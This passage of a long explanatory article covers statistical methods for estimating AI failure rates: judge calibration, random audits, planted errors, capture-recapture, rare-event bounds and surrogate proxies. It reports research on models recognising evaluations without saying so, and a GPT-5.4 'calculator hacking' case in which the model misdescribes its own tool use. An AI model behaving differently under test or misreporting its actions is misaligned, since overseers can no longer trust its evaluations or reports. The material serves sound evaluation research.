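In the simulations, one model's true accuracy was five percentage points higher than the other's. Fiedler first varied the judge's J while keeping it 0.05 apart for the two models. As J fell, the shared correction became more biased, and its confidence intervals contained the true gap less often than they should. Fiedler then fixed J at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other. By the time the difference reached 0.3, the shared correction was further from the true gap than the judge's raw verdicts were. PPI++, with labels from each model,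 stayed close to the true gap in both simulations.

For the real test, Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the right choice. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and took the labels for the shared correction from Qwen 2.5 only. In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's.

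| Estimated lead of Gemma 3 in biology, in points (95% interval) | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration, twice the labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as shared calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

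The raw verdicts and the shared correction both put the wrong model ahead. The correction made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B, and its interval for the difference between the models was far from zero. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The shared correction applied the higher rate to both, so it counted many of Gemma 3's correct answers as wrong and estimated its accuracy at 24.4%, when the true figure was 76.6%.

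Separate calibration removed the false confidence, but its intervals were too wide to be useful because J for Gemma 3 was only 0.09 with Mistral Large and 0.18 with Gemma 4 31B. PPI++ gave the correct direction but too large a lead, and with Mistral Large its interval excluded the true value.

An evaluator who had measured J for each model would have expected the problem in biology, because the difference in J was large and clearly not due to chance. On the mathematics questions, the difference in J was small enough to be chance, and the two models were almost equally accurate. Even so, the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ estimated the difference in accuracy to be within a point of zero.

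This evidence comes from one benchmark and one pair of older models, so it does not show how often shared calibration fails. But checking whether J is the same for two models requires labels from both, so the check offsets some of the labeling that sharing calibration saves.

### Finding out what a detector misses

All of these corrections depend on someone having found failures that the detector missed. Evaluators often review only the flagged cases, because that is where most of the failures seem to be. This shows what share of the flags are correct, but it leaves the detector's sensitivity unknown.

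Suppose A carries out 100,000 tasks. The detector flags 1,195 of them, and reviewers confirm that 200 of these are hidden failures. In this example, there are actually 500 hidden failures, so the detector caught 40% of them. But the reviewers would see the same flags if it had caught all of 200 failures, or 10% of 2,000. Choi and colleagues connect this to what medical statisticians call verification bias, which arises when a test's result influences who gets the more reliable examination.

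In the worst case, the detector flags nothing for people to review. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them found 23 distinct defects. With no flags, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a failure rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate.

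In a set of 220 conversations, the language model that judged them flagged a suspected bug in 125. But the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so none of these flags counted. Correcting for missed failures therefore requires the sensitivity of the whole process, from detecting a failure to counting it.

#### Random audits of unflagged cases

The most direct remedy is to have people review a random sample of the unflagged cases. Of A's 100,000 tasks, 98,805 have no flag, and 300 of these contain hidden failures. A review of 1,000 unflagged tasks would find about three. Three in 1,000 implies roughly 296 missed failures among all the unflagged tasks. The detector caught 200, so its estimated sensitivity is 200 out of 496, or about 40%.

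With so few failures, the sensitivity estimate depends heavily on chance. An audit that found one failure would put sensitivity at 67%, and an audit that found six would put it at 25%. About one audit in 20 would find none and put it at 100%.

Auditors can often improve on a simple random sample by dividing the cases into groups, sampling at random within each group, and weighting the results by group size. Choi and colleagues tested this on 8,000 answers from GPT-5.5, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human labels, the estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when each group got the same number of labels, and by 2.5 points when larger groups got more. The estimate stays unbiased even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, because the sampling within each group is random.

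#### Deliberately planted failures

An evaluator who cannot find enough real failures can create some. Ghafouri took agent runs that had passed two automatic checks and inserted one clinical error into a copy of each, making 416 faulty runs in all. Because the location of every error was known, Ghafouri could measure sensitivity without searching for failures. The results varied enormously by type of error:

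| Planted error | Benchmark's own grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of six language-model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check (38) | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported clinical value (60) | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong medical code (60) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All eight types (416) | 91% | 71% | 87% |

An overall sensitivity of 91% or 87% therefore depends on the mix of errors the researcher chose to plant. If most of an agent's real mistakes are misreported values, the judges will catch far fewer than 87% of them.

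The planted errors had shown that the grader overlooks missing laboratory checks, and this seems to matter in practice. Ghafouri also ran the rule-based checker on 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted, and it flagged nine. In all nine, the agent had rightly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision.

Planted failures are most useful for finding such blind spots. They give a trustworthy estimate of the detector's overall sensitivity only if they resemble real failures in kind and difficulty, and an evaluator who has seen few real failures can't easily judge that.

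#### Two independent detectors

Two detectors can be used to estimate how many failures both missed, even without knowing the sensitivity of either. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose that after reviewers remove the false flags, one detector has found 30 real failures and another has found 20, with 12 on both lists. The first detector found 12 of the second's 20 failures, which suggests that its sensitivity is 60%. If the 30 failures it found are 60% of all failures, there are about 50 in total. The two lists together contain 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different failures, which leaves about 12 that neither detector found.

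This works only if the second detector is no more likely to catch the failures the first one caught than any others. Chatterjee and Bhuyan (2017), in *On the estimation of population size*, note that real data often break this assumption. Suppose there are really 100 failures, 50 of them obvious and 50 too subtle for either detector to find. If the detectors work independently on the obvious ones, they can again find 30 and 20, with 12 in common. The estimate is still 50, but the detectors have missed 62 failures instead of 12.

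Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If there are 50 failures but the detectors specialise in different kinds, they might find 30 and 20 with only 6 in common, and the formula would give 100.

An evaluator can't tell which of these situations applies from the counts of two lists alone. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021), which applies the method to job vacancies, explains that a model that allows for dependence between the lists has more unknowns than there are counts. More detectors help, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for useful estimates in software inspection at four inspectors.

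However, several language models may not be independent inspectors. Ghafouri's six judges largely missed the same errors, so combining them raised J only to 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single judge. Adding the rule-based checker to a majority vote of the judges raised the share of planted errors caught from 87% to 97%. An evaluator using capture-recapture should therefore pair detectors that work in different ways, and treat the estimated total as a likely minimum if both tend to catch the same failures.

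### When the model recognises the test

A detector can only catch failures that occur while it is running. If a model recognises some tests and behaves better in them, the evaluation will catch a smaller share of its failures than of other models' failures. Planted failures cannot reveal this difference, because they only measure how often the detector catches failures that do occur.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, asked two versions of Claude after an interaction whether it had been a test (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*). Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests, and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An evaluator who counted only unprompted remarks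 would have concluded that recognition had fallen.

If each model behaved perfectly in every test it recognised, a detector with 40% sensitivity would in effect catch 35% of the older model's failures and 22% of the newer one's. This assumption is extreme, and the institute's figures do not show how recognition changed either model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite some studies that found large effects on behaviour and others that found small ones.

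Recognizing a test can even make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a comparison of how six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although they said far more often there that they were being tested. Many had guessed the test's purpose wrongly. When a model thought it was supposed to resist malicious instructions, it respected the warning only 22.8% of the time, compared with 61.3% when it guessed the purpose correctly. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match the tests to real cases. Still, without a comparison like this, an evaluator cannot know whether recognition has raised or lowered a test's failure rate, and correcting for the detector's errors will not remove that effect.

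## Bounding failures too rare to appear in a test

Even a perfect detector finds nothing if no failure happens during the test. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) had language models use a software tool that failed at random, at eight preset rates. At the three lowest rates, from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10,000, the main run produced no failures. An evaluator who sees no failures can't tell that the true rate is above zero, as Mao could from having set it, but can work out how high it might be.

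### The rule of three

Suppose each task has the same chance p of a failure, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, a test of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of coming out clean, so a clean result would be no surprise. To find an upper bound, the evaluator looks for the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

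Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 95% means that if the true failure rate is above the bound, fewer than one test in 20 will show no failures. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

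The rule of three is slightly too cautious for small tests. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, uses the exact formula and gets upper limits of 13.9% for no events in 20 trials and 5.4% for none in 54. The rule of three gives 15% and 5.6%.

A detector that catches only a share s of failures will find one in a given task with probability p × s. The bound becomes

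p ≈ 3/(n × s),

provided that people check every flag and discard the false alarms. In the running example, an evaluator with perfect detection could rule out a rate of 5 hidden failures per 1,000 after about 600 clean tasks. At 40% sensitivity, it takes about 1,500. The detector will also flag about 15 failure-free tasks among the 1,500, and someone has to examine each one. If its true sensitivity is 20%, and the evaluator has overestimated it, the same 1,500 tasks rule out only 10 per 1,000.

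Even a good system can easily have a failure detected during testing. If an assistant has 1 hidden failure per 1,000 tasks, the detector has a 45% chance of catching at least one in 1,500 tasks. The evaluator can still calculate a bound, but the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 after one confirmed failure and 6.3 after two. One confirmed failure in 1,500 tasks therefore gives an upper limit of 7.9 failures per 1,000 tasks.

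These bounds require the evaluator to fix the number of tasks in advance. Someone who recalculates the bound after every task, and stops as soon as it looks low enough, has many chances to be wrong. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a bound that stays valid no matter when testing stops. It limits the chance that the next task will reveal a new kind of failure. I. J. Good's classic 1953 estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tasks. If 1,000 tasks reveal eight kinds of failure, five of them only once, the estimate is 5 in 1,000. On records of real coding-agent sessions, Li and colleagues' bound was tighter than simple bounds based on Good's estimate.

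These bounds assume that the test tasks are independent and drawn in the same proportions as in real use. Li and colleagues also cover tests with a different mix of tasks, if the evaluator knows how the mix differs. Independence is harder to guarantee. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) warns that answers may be correlated, for example because of temporary faults in the service running the model, which may make the bounds too optimistic. For a similar reason, 600 variations on 20 tasks give much weaker evidence than 600 unrelated tasks.

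### How the volume of use changes the conclusion

Broadwater multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. If a test of 600 tasks finds no failures and detection is perfect, the failure rate could still be as high as 5 per 1,000. A firm that gives the assistant 200 tasks a year would expect at most one hidden failure a year, but a service that handles a million tasks a day could have 5,000 daily. To show that a deployment will produce fewer than one failure on average, the evaluator would need a clean test three times as large as the deployment. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with a billion people running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can occur many times.

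Kaur calculates how much a test with no failures should shift an evaluator's odds between a given failure rate and half that rate. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a test of that size produces no failures, the odds favouring a rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100 rise by a factor of about 14. For 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000, the factor is only 1.3. For 1 in 200,000 over 1 in 100,000, the odds rise by about 0.3%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing about which rate is correct.

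A test that better distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones can help far more than additional prompts. Kaur imagines an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed attack shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 prompts without a failure would when comparing failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. These success rates are invented, and an evaluator would have to estimate both, since an attack that works equally well on safe and dangerous models doesn't help distinguish them.

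### Forecasting from near misses

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt may produce a harmful answer once in ten tries and another once in a billion. A pass-or-fail score treats a refusal of either prompt the same. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, and uses it to forecast failures in large deployments from small tests in which none occurred.

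They first measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. They convert each p into a score that rises with it:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share often follows a straight line:

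ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. The worst of n prompts should have a score of roughly ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, where S(ψ) = 1/n. Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-worst has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), the worst has 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the line passes through both. The exponent moves a third of the way to zero between these two points, and on the line it does so again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is therefore about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

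To test the straight-line method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, which fell to a factor of about 20 with 1,000 test prompts. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by an average of 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250, and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

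Those errors are large partly because the target was one exact sentence, which the models were very unlikely to produce. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly and counted those that contained a key piece of information. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they also correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

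Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too, and their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. Attackers who change their approach after a refusal break this assumption. The method also assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this over at most three orders of magnitude, but a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion covers six. A kind of failure that produces no near misses in the test will not affect the line.

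### Replaying real conversations

Realistic prompts can come from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer from each, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write a new one. Another model then graded the new answers, and the researchers used the share with a given failure as their forecast of that failure's rate after release.

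OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 releases. GPT-5.4's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real software around the model, which engineers may be able to fix.

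For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecasts were no better overall than assuming each failure would stay as common as it was with the previous model. But they were better for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about before release. Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise the test. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the traditional evaluations.

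Williams and colleagues also calculated how common a new kind of failure would have to be for them to find it. They audited about 700,000 samples of GPT-5.4's real use and assumed that they would notice any new kind of failure that occurred at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds and a 5% chance of missing any of them, they got a threshold of 2.86 per 100,000, or about 20 expected occurrences in the sample. The rule of three gives a lower threshold for the same sample, 0.43 per 100,000, because it assumes that a single occurrence is enough to notice a failure.

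The higher threshold is more realistic, but it still depends on the audit always detecting a failure that appears ten times. The main evidence for this is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before an earlier release, but that failure was relatively common. The audit would usually miss much rarer failures, because one that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million.

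Simulation relies on people using the new model much as they used the old one, but a new tool may attract requests that nobody made before. Outside researchers also cannot see OpenAI's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one.

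### Making rare failures appear more often

Engineers have long studied rare failures by making them more common and then correcting for the change. In importance sampling, the evaluator draws answers from a version of the model biased to fail more often, and weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the biased one. If the original model would give a certain answer once in a million tries and the biased one gives it once in ten, each occurrence counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* applies this method to the answers to a single prompt. It warns that the estimate can become very noisy or collapse if the biased model rarely produces the failures that account for much of the original model's risk.

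In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model rather than a biased one. They repeatedly shift effort to the half-written answers that seem most likely to end in a failure. They choose these answers using the model's internal representations, which outsiders cannot read in a closed model.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only a model's answers. They break a rare event into a series of more common ones. In one test, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 6,000 tokens, or word pieces, in response to an artificial prompt. The longest tenth of the first 1,000 answers had at least 492 tokens. They altered the prompts behind those answers, kept only changes that still produced at least 492, and found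 that the longest tenth now had at least 1,022. Another round raised the threshold to 2,243. Among prompts that reached this level, 23.3% also reached 6,000. The estimate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233,

or about 1 in 4,300. This took 3,700 answers, in which direct sampling would have found about one case.

The method needs a failure that comes in degrees, because it uses mild cases to reach severe ones. It suits excessive length better than file deletion, which either happens or does not. The prompts are also strange, because Eshra and colleagues generate them from the vocabulary of a small second model. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of them. Changing the second model sometimes changed the estimate by a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues say their figures do not estimate how often a failure occurs in use, but can be used to compare models given the same prompts.

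In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead calculate a lower bound on the chance that a model answers a prompt harmfully. The model's possible answers form a tree that branches at every word, and the model gives each branch a probability. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful branches and add up their probabilities. The total can never exceed the true chance of a harmful answer, however poor the search, as long as the program that labels answers as harmful is correct.

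Researchers found that a small Llama model would give a harmful answer to a request for bomb ingredients at least 4 times in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation produced no harmful answers, which showed only that the rate was below about 5%. The lower bound proves that the failure can happen, but not that it is rare, since the true rate could be anywhere between the two figures. The bound covers only one prompt, so it requires no assumption about the distribution of prompts, but it also cannot show how often users will encounter the failure.

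### Weighting failures by how common each request is

A test filled with risky requests overstates the failure rate in use, unless the evaluator weights each kind of request by how often it occurs:

failure rate in use = Σ (share of requests of kind k) × (failure rate for kind k), summed over all kinds.

Suppose 10% of assistant A's tasks involve deleting or overwriting files. It has 32 hidden failures per 1,000 of these tasks and 2 per 1,000 of the others. Its overall rate is still (0.1 × 32) + (0.9 × 2) = 5 per 1,000. A test in which half the tasks involved deleting or overwriting files would find 17 per 1,000.

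If another assistant completed 600 of these file-changing tasks without a failure, and detection was perfect, its failure rate on them would be below about 5 per 1,000. Because these tasks make up 10% of its work, they would add at most about 0.5 failures per 1,000 tasks overall, but the test would not cover the other 90%.

For harmful requests, Yu and colleagues multiply the share that a model does not refuse by how often people make such requests. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on a safety benchmark and the frequency of each kind of request in WildChat. Their formula gives:

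| Kind of request | Requests per million | Share not refused | Requests not refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 500 | 2.2% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 1,400 | 4.9% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 7,900 | 19.4% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 59,300 | 15.2% | 9,014 |

Yu and colleagues' formula puts sexual content well ahead of violence because people request sexual content much more often, even though the model refuses a larger share of those requests. The results they print for the last two rows do not follow from the formula and put violence ahead.

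To turn these counts into harm, an evaluator would still have to multiply each by its weight, wᵢ. The formula also assumes the benchmark's requests are about as hard to refuse as those real users make. A kind of request absent from past conversations gets a weight of zero, however badly the model handles it.

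## Choosing a proxy for a failure that cannot be observed directly

The detectors and bounds described so far need a person or program to recognise a failure during the test. Nobody can do that if the damage appears a year later, or if finding it would take weeks of investigation for every task. An evaluator then has to measure something else and infer the failure from it.

### Three kinds of proxy

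In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth classifies proxies by how they differ from the target. A *subset proxy* counts some of the things that matter and ignores the rest, as when people judge their health by their step count. A *simplified proxy* covers everything that matters but combines it by a cruder formula, such as an unweighted sum of two qualities when nobody knows the right weights. A *correlated proxy* measures something the evaluator doesn't care about in itself but expects to rise and fall with the target.

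In the running example, a count of visible failures is a subset proxy, and it wrongly ranks assistant B ahead. A count that treats every failure as equally bad is a simplified proxy. It gives 205 failures for A and 165 for B, so B still ranks ahead even though the evaluator has found every failure. A rough weight would fix this, because A ranks ahead whenever a hidden failure is more than 5 times as bad as a visible one. But an evaluator who can't observe hidden failures can't include them at any weight, and so can only use a correlated proxy.

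### Why correlation is not enough

Suppose a program that searches code for suspicious patterns gives 50 warnings per 1,000 tasks for assistant A and 30 for assistant B. On every project, A has exactly one hidden failure for every ten warnings, and B has one for every two. Within each assistant's work, the number of warnings therefore predicts the number of hidden failures perfectly. Yet B has three times as many hidden failures as A (15 against 5), despite having fewer warnings. This could happen if B's developers had trained it to avoid harmless patterns that set off the checker, so that a larger share of the remaining warnings were serious.

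*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) makes the same argument about medical trials. Researchers often use a *surrogate endpoint*, a result they can measure sooner or more cheaply than the outcome patients care about. In a trial of the drug finasteride, fewer men on the drug than on placebo developed prostate cancer, but a larger share of their cancers were high-grade, the kind more likely to kill. Deaths from cancer could therefore rise even as the number of cancers fell, though this is only a possibility because the trial's endpoint was cancer, not death.

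Hormone replacement therapy lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, but a randomised trial found that the combination of oestrogen and progestin increased cardiac events. Statins also lower cholesterol, and they do reduce cardiac events. Cholesterol is therefore a good proxy for the effect of statins but a misleading one for the effect of hormone therapy. Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, require that a treatment's effect on the surrogate, or proxy, reliably predict its effect on the outcome.

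### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice turned this requirement into a formal definition, which *Informed decision‐making* quotes. A surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment has any effect on it is also a valid test of whether the treatment has any effect on the true outcome. Write Y for the outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment that a patient received. Leaving aside details that concern the timing of events, Prentice's main criterion is

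P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

Once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they received must not improve our prediction of their outcome. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and a treatment effect on the surrogate must change the average risk of the outcome.

Warnings fail the main criterion, because 30 warnings correspond to 3 hidden failures for A and 15 for B. Most real proxies would probably fail it too. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and the reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. Checking the main criterion also requires outcomes from both treatment groups, and an evaluator who has those can compare them directly.

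### The surrogate paradox and the CAST trial

A treatment can improve a surrogate and still make outcomes worse, even when patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, studies when this *surrogate paradox* can arise. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out. First, patients with better surrogate values must tend to have better outcomes, both with and without the treatment. Second, the treatment must not increase the share of patients whose surrogate value falls below any given threshold. Third, among patients with the same surrogate value, those on the treatment must do at least as well as those off it. A failure mode that the surrogate does not measure can break the third condition, because the treatment can then cause harm without worsening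 the surrogate value.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic case. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and CAST tested whether drugs that suppress the extra beats would save lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, then randomly assigned only the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs suppressed to an active drug or a placebo. Everyone who then took the drugs had therefore already done well on the proxy, suppression of extra beats.

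The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of 10 months. Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%).

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
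| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

Deaths from abnormal rhythms, which the researchers had hoped to prevent, were more than twice as common on the drugs. Only a comparison of deaths could reveal this harm, because the count of extra beats did not measure it. The researchers still did not know how the drugs caused the harm when they published the final results, so a more careful list of possible side effects might not have helped.

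Evidence against a proxy or a treatment also has limits. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the CAST result too widely, to patients with heart conditions the trial had not studied.

### Testing proxies against past experiments

Online companies have an advantage over medical researchers, because they run hundreds of randomised experiments. In an A/B test, some users get a changed version of the product and the rest keep the old one. The company's reference measure, such as whether subscribers stay for six months, is often too slow or noisy to settle one test. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, describes a widely used procedure for choosing a faster proxy:

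1. Collect an archive of past experiments that measured both the reference measure and the candidate proxies.
2. For each experiment, estimate the effect of the change on each candidate and on the reference measure.
3. Rank the candidates by how closely their effects agree with the effects on the reference measure across the archive.

Each experiment supplies one data point, however many users it had. This matters because an association across users can differ from an association across interventions. For example, users who click more may also buy more, but a company that switches to clickbait headlines can raise clicks and lower purchases.

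A proxy can be too noisy to judge individual cases and still predict the overall effect of a change. The paper *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a team at Meta that wanted to know how product changes affected customers' failure to pay, which takes more than 60 days to become clear. A model that predicted nonpayment immediately was too noisy to pass the precision checks on individual cases. However, across 27 comparisons from 22 experiments, the predicted effects accounted for 82% of the variation in the later effects and had the same direction in 23 of them. (Meta altered its published figures to protect confidential data, but kept their relative sizes.) The team now uses the model to decide whether an effect is good or bad, and waits for the real outcome when it needs the size.

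A good proxy must also respond strongly enough to show up in a test of ordinary size. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two requirements in one formula, which they applied to 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system:

quality = ρ / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects).

Here ρ is the correlation across experiments between the true effects on the proxy and on the reference measure. The noise variance is the variance of the chance error in the proxy's measured effect in the new experiment. The formula divides it by the variance of the proxy's true effects across experiments.

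The best proxy depends on the size of the test. Suppose one candidate has a ρ of 0.9 but eight times as much noise variance as true variance, so its quality is 0.9/√(1 + 8) = 0.30. Another has a ρ of only 0.6 but 0.44 times as much noise variance as true variance, so its quality is 0.6/√(1 + 0.44) = 0.50, and it is the better choice. With 100 times as many users, the noise variance falls to a hundredth, the two values become 0.87 and 0.60, and the first candidate is better.

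An evaluator who has a noisy result for the reference measure can combine it with the proxy. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) estimates the weights from past experiments, an approach Netflix uses. In Chou's simulation, the true effects on the proxy and the reference measure have a correlation of 0.8. With both metrics on the same scale, the method gives the proxy 99% of the weight when each group has 1,000 users, and 56% when each has 20,000.

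### Checking the sample behind a proxy

Darmon and colleagues organise their checks into four levels. At the first, they check whether the cases with reference labels represent the population. At the other three, they check whether the proxy matches the reference on individual cases, whether it gives the same overall answer as the reference, and whether the relationship between the two holds in other settings, such as other experiments or periods.

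The order matters, as Meta found when it looked for a proxy for expert review of scam accounts. Experts labelled about 42,000 accounts from a queue with a far higher share of suspicious accounts than the platform as a whole. Scams made up 31.9% of the labelled sample but an estimated 3.0% of the population. One candidate proxy, a larger-scale human review, agreed strongly with the experts within the sample. After Darmon and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble the population, the human review caught only 17.3% of scams, and two classifiers based on language models caught 31.6% and 30.1%. These reweighted figures are uncertain because a small part of the sample carries most of the weight. Meta rejected all three proxies.

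### The surrogate index

One early sign may reflect only part of a later effect. In 2019 the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining several early signs into a *surrogate index*. The analyst starts with older data that include both the early signs S and the long-term outcome Y, and fits a model that predicts Y from S. In a new experiment, the analyst applies the model to every user's early signs and calculates

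estimated long-term effect = average prediction with the change − average prediction without it.

This works if the early signs carry the whole effect of the change, which is Prentice's main criterion applied to all of them together. The link between early signs and outcome must also be the same in the older data as in the new experiment. If the change also acts in other ways, then

true effect = effect through the early signs + effect by other routes,

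and the index leaves out the second term. An index for the two assistants might combine warnings, complaints and the amount of work that users undo in the first week. It would still miss any hidden failure of B's that had produced none of these. More early signs would help, but the index alone cannot show that they carry the whole effect.

*PROXIMA* (2026) cites a test of the surrogate index on 200 A/B tests at Netflix, with 1,098 test arms. Predictions from the first 14 days were consistent with the 63-day outcomes 95% of the time, but the precision for launch decisions was 79%, so the 63-day outcomes did not support about one in five of the changes that the index favoured for launch. The 95% figure therefore overstates how reliable the index is for deciding what to launch. Even 63 days is too short to detect harm that takes a year to appear.

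### A high correlation can still pick the wrong winner

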